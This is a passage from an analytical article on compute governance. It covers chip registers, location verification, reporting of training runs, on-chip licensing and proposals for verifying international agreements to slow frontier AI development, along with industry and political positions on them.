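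Chip makers cannot block every control, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, treats shutting down a whole data centre as the last resort. An authority that controls the site can cut the power to every chip from one place without Nvidia's help. Governments could also halt production at the handful of factories that make advanced chips. Industry resistance may therefore delay precise controls for years while leaving governments free to use blunt ones. BIS's licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries is fairly blunt, since it covers legitimate data centres as well as suspicious ones.

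### Five measures, from a register to a licence

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports on computing use, four include cryptographic proof of training, and four include kill switches. The table orders five measures by how much they would require of industry. The column on who would lose most is a judgement based on the companies' interests.

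| Measure | Who would build or run it | Who would lose most | Existing commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chip makers, server makers and resellers | Resellers that keep their customers secret | Serial numbers, stock and warranty records |
| Location checks | Chip makers | Buyers who divert chips, and operators of secret sites | Fleet monitoring and theft prevention |
| Reports of large training runs | AI developers and cloud companies | Developers with plans to hide from rivals | Billing by the chip-hour |
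| Proof of what a chip computed | Chip makers and AI developers | Developers, through lost secrecy and perhaps speed | Confidential computing, in part |
| Operating licences | Chip makers and a licensing authority | Foreign owners, and chip makers if those owners buy elsewhere | Software that checks a licence online |

With a register, companies would report every transfer of an AI chip to a shared ledger, so auditors could see who last held a missing chip. Each chip would need an identity that its owner could not remove or copy. Sastry and colleagues said in 2024 that engineers still had to work out how to add such an identity cheaply. The signing keys in recent Nvidia chips may already provide most of what is needed.

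A commercial use can lower industry resistance to chip tracking, as Nvidia's location software shows. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software relies on the GPUs' confidential-computing features, which protect data while a chip processes it. Customers wanted these features and fleet monitoring for their own reasons, so Nvidia had most of a location system before any law required one.

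Reporting large training runs would require no new hardware, so chip makers have little power to block it. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and already know how much computing each customer uses. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government before the largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that reporting is practical, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate reports would be if companies wanted to deceive. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It has done so with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where users were not trying to disguise their work.

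Proving what a chip computed is harder. In one approach, a developer keeps a log of a training run, and the chips sign it as they work. Inspectors then choose parts of the log at random, rerun them with the same code and data, and compare the results. If the developer has falsified a share *f* of the log and the inspectors rerun *n* parts, then:

chance of finding a false part = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the log is false, rerunning 60 parts gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. In a log of 10,000 parts, that is 0.6 per cent of the work. But the method cannot detect training on chips that the developer never declared, and inspectors may see the code and data that the developer most wants to keep from rivals.

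James Petrie and his colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which would do the checking inside the machine. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", which would monitor every instruction and data transfer and could count the chip's operations. The design is flexible because the processor could enforce different rules over time. Petrie has pointed out that Nvidia's processors already hold signing keys. Ansari warns that FlexHEG would be a single point of failure, and says that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Confidential computing, a related product, also proves to outsiders how a chip is set up, but customers buy it to protect their own data, whereas FlexHEG would restrict what they could do.

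Nvidia would have less power to block monitoring if the method worked from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data entering and leaving a cluster, so that two governments would not have to trust the same processor. If this works, inspectors could add equipment around existing chips without the chip maker's help. They would first have to find the clusters, a problem the paper does not address.

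An operating licence would stop a chip from working without permission. Foster plans a bill for 2027 under which each advanced chip would check its licence before connecting, but he has not published the text. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, his 2025 version, which would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, was much harder to build than a location check. Petrie has proposed one design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block cuts off essential circuits until a new signed licence arrives. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5 per cent of an H100.

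Running the licensing system may be a bigger problem than the hardware. If each licence lasted 30 days, chips renewed at the last moment, and expiry dates were evenly spread, a three-day failure of the licensing system would stop a tenth of the chips, or 500 in a data centre with 5,000. Renewing every licence a week early would prevent this, but it would not reassure an owner in Jakarta who fears that the US government will refuse to renew during a trade dispute. That owner would have paid in full for the machines, unlike businesses that accept licence checks on software they rent.

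### Would location checks lead to the rest?

Some supporters, such as Rehman, value tracking partly because it could help verify a treaty later. A treaty would need a reliable identity for each chip, a way to locate it, and officials who follow up on missing chips. The Chip Security Act could produce a first version of all three.

One reason to start early, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, is that once every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. That search would already be hard, and more chips go untracked every year. The study cites Epoch AI's finding that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its survey of large data centres located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total.

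The Act would help less with wider control of computing power than its supporters might hope, because it exempts chips in the United States. An agreement to slow AI development would have to cover American data centres, where much of the most advanced training takes place, and China would be unlikely to accept an American agency's assurances about those centres.

Including those data centres would also change which companies support tracking. Microsoft and Anthropic can gain from export controls because the restrictions fall mainly on foreign buyers and Chinese competitors. But under a treaty, inspectors would visit the two companies' sites and ask about their training runs. A company's support for keeping chips out of China is poor evidence that it would accept the checks a treaty needs.

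Opponents fear that each requirement will lead to another. They have some reason to, because Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, sees tracking as part of a larger effort to control AI. In 2025 he told Reuters that he worried about Chinese weapons and also about China working on artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. He called it "as immediate as nuclear technology".

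In early 2026 American officials also considered a draft rule that combined monitoring with a limit on use, according to The Indian Express's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a licence. An exemption would have required the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to run software that stopped them from being linked to others in a cluster. Officials considered this limit before Congress had required any location checks, so blocking the checks would not necessarily have prevented the limit.

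Washington has also withdrawn or weakened such duties. Trump revoked the order on reporting training runs, his administration dropped the diffusion rule, and Huizenga's amendment to the Chip Security Act removed the study of ways to modify chips. The next step may depend more on what location checks find. Foster's case for operating licences would be stronger if checks exposed thousands of chips in China that nobody could recover or switch off, and weaker if they deterred most smuggling.

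Critics also worry about surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act "does not permit government surveillance". That is too sweeping, because the Commerce Department could keep a register of chips' locations and users. A customer who thinks a supplier knows too much can look for another, but it is harder to avoid a government that controls exports from every American chip maker.

A government could also use this power for purposes unrelated to safety. Under the 2026 draft, foreign countries that wanted 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft might help prevent chip diversion, but that its global reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies.

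Even supporters of compute governance take this danger seriously. Sastry and colleagues ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" could misuse a chip register, and recommend legal safeguards and regular reviews of which chips the controls cover. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. An operating licence could work the same way, with several governments holding keys so that none could shut down another's data centres alone. The plan Foster has described so far does not divide power in this way.

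### Agreements to slow AI development

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post that reprints the text. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories want the ability to slow AI development later but do not ask for a slowdown now.

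Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies want such tools. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none can risk doing so alone. An agreement would therefore need a way to verify the slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, as Fortune (2026) reported.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors might verify such restrictions. They would first locate most of the world's AI chips, including every cluster of more than trivial size, and then check that the chips were doing only permitted work, such as running existing models, and not training large new ones. Location checks could help inspectors find the chips but not determine what the chips were doing.

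Even this might not be enough for the "automated AI development" named in the letter, which means AI systems doing the research that improves AI. A monitoring system may be unable to distinguish a model designing its own successor from one writing code for a bank, since both may look like permitted use of an existing model. The 2026 paper says inspectors would have to make sure that a capable model was not doing prohibited research. That means learning something about what its users ask it to do, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

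Small hidden data centres are another weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in under ten months. The chips smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025 could fill many such sites. Tavenner compares their total computing power to that of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

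The letter does not mention chip registers, location checks or operating licences. When they endorsed the letter, OpenAI said it hoped to help develop "tools and mechanisms", and Anthropic spoke only of "tools". Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, called for "credible, verifiable international coordination" but did not say what companies should have to install. Sastry and four of his co-authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote about chip-level measures in 2024, but their paper says it does not represent their employers' views.

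The vague wording probably helped attract signatures. Thezvi argues that people who disagreed about the danger could sign because the letter asked only for preparation. A specific demand for chip-level checks might have divided them. It would also have committed their employers to share information about their data centres, which both companies have a commercial reason to avoid.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, but in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* the month before, he had put more weight on export controls than on mutual checks. The Decoder describes his idea of cooperation as mainly an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to keep autocracies out. Such an alliance could slow China without its consent, but a slowdown that both countries could verify would need Chinese inspectors, or equipment that China trusted, in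 American data centres. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who also signed, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

Some advocates of a binding agreement accept that it would hurt American companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The paper acknowledges that this would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information through verification, and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argues that racing ahead would be worse.

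Chip-level tools may also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If they had started in April 2026, the system would have been ready between late 2031 and 2034. Wolfe wrote that many experts think it plausible that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, will happen within two years. An agreement within that time would have to rely on inspectors, cloud companies' usage records and electricity meters. AI developers and the cloud companies that host them would have to provide most of the access these checks need, whatever Nvidia put in its chips.
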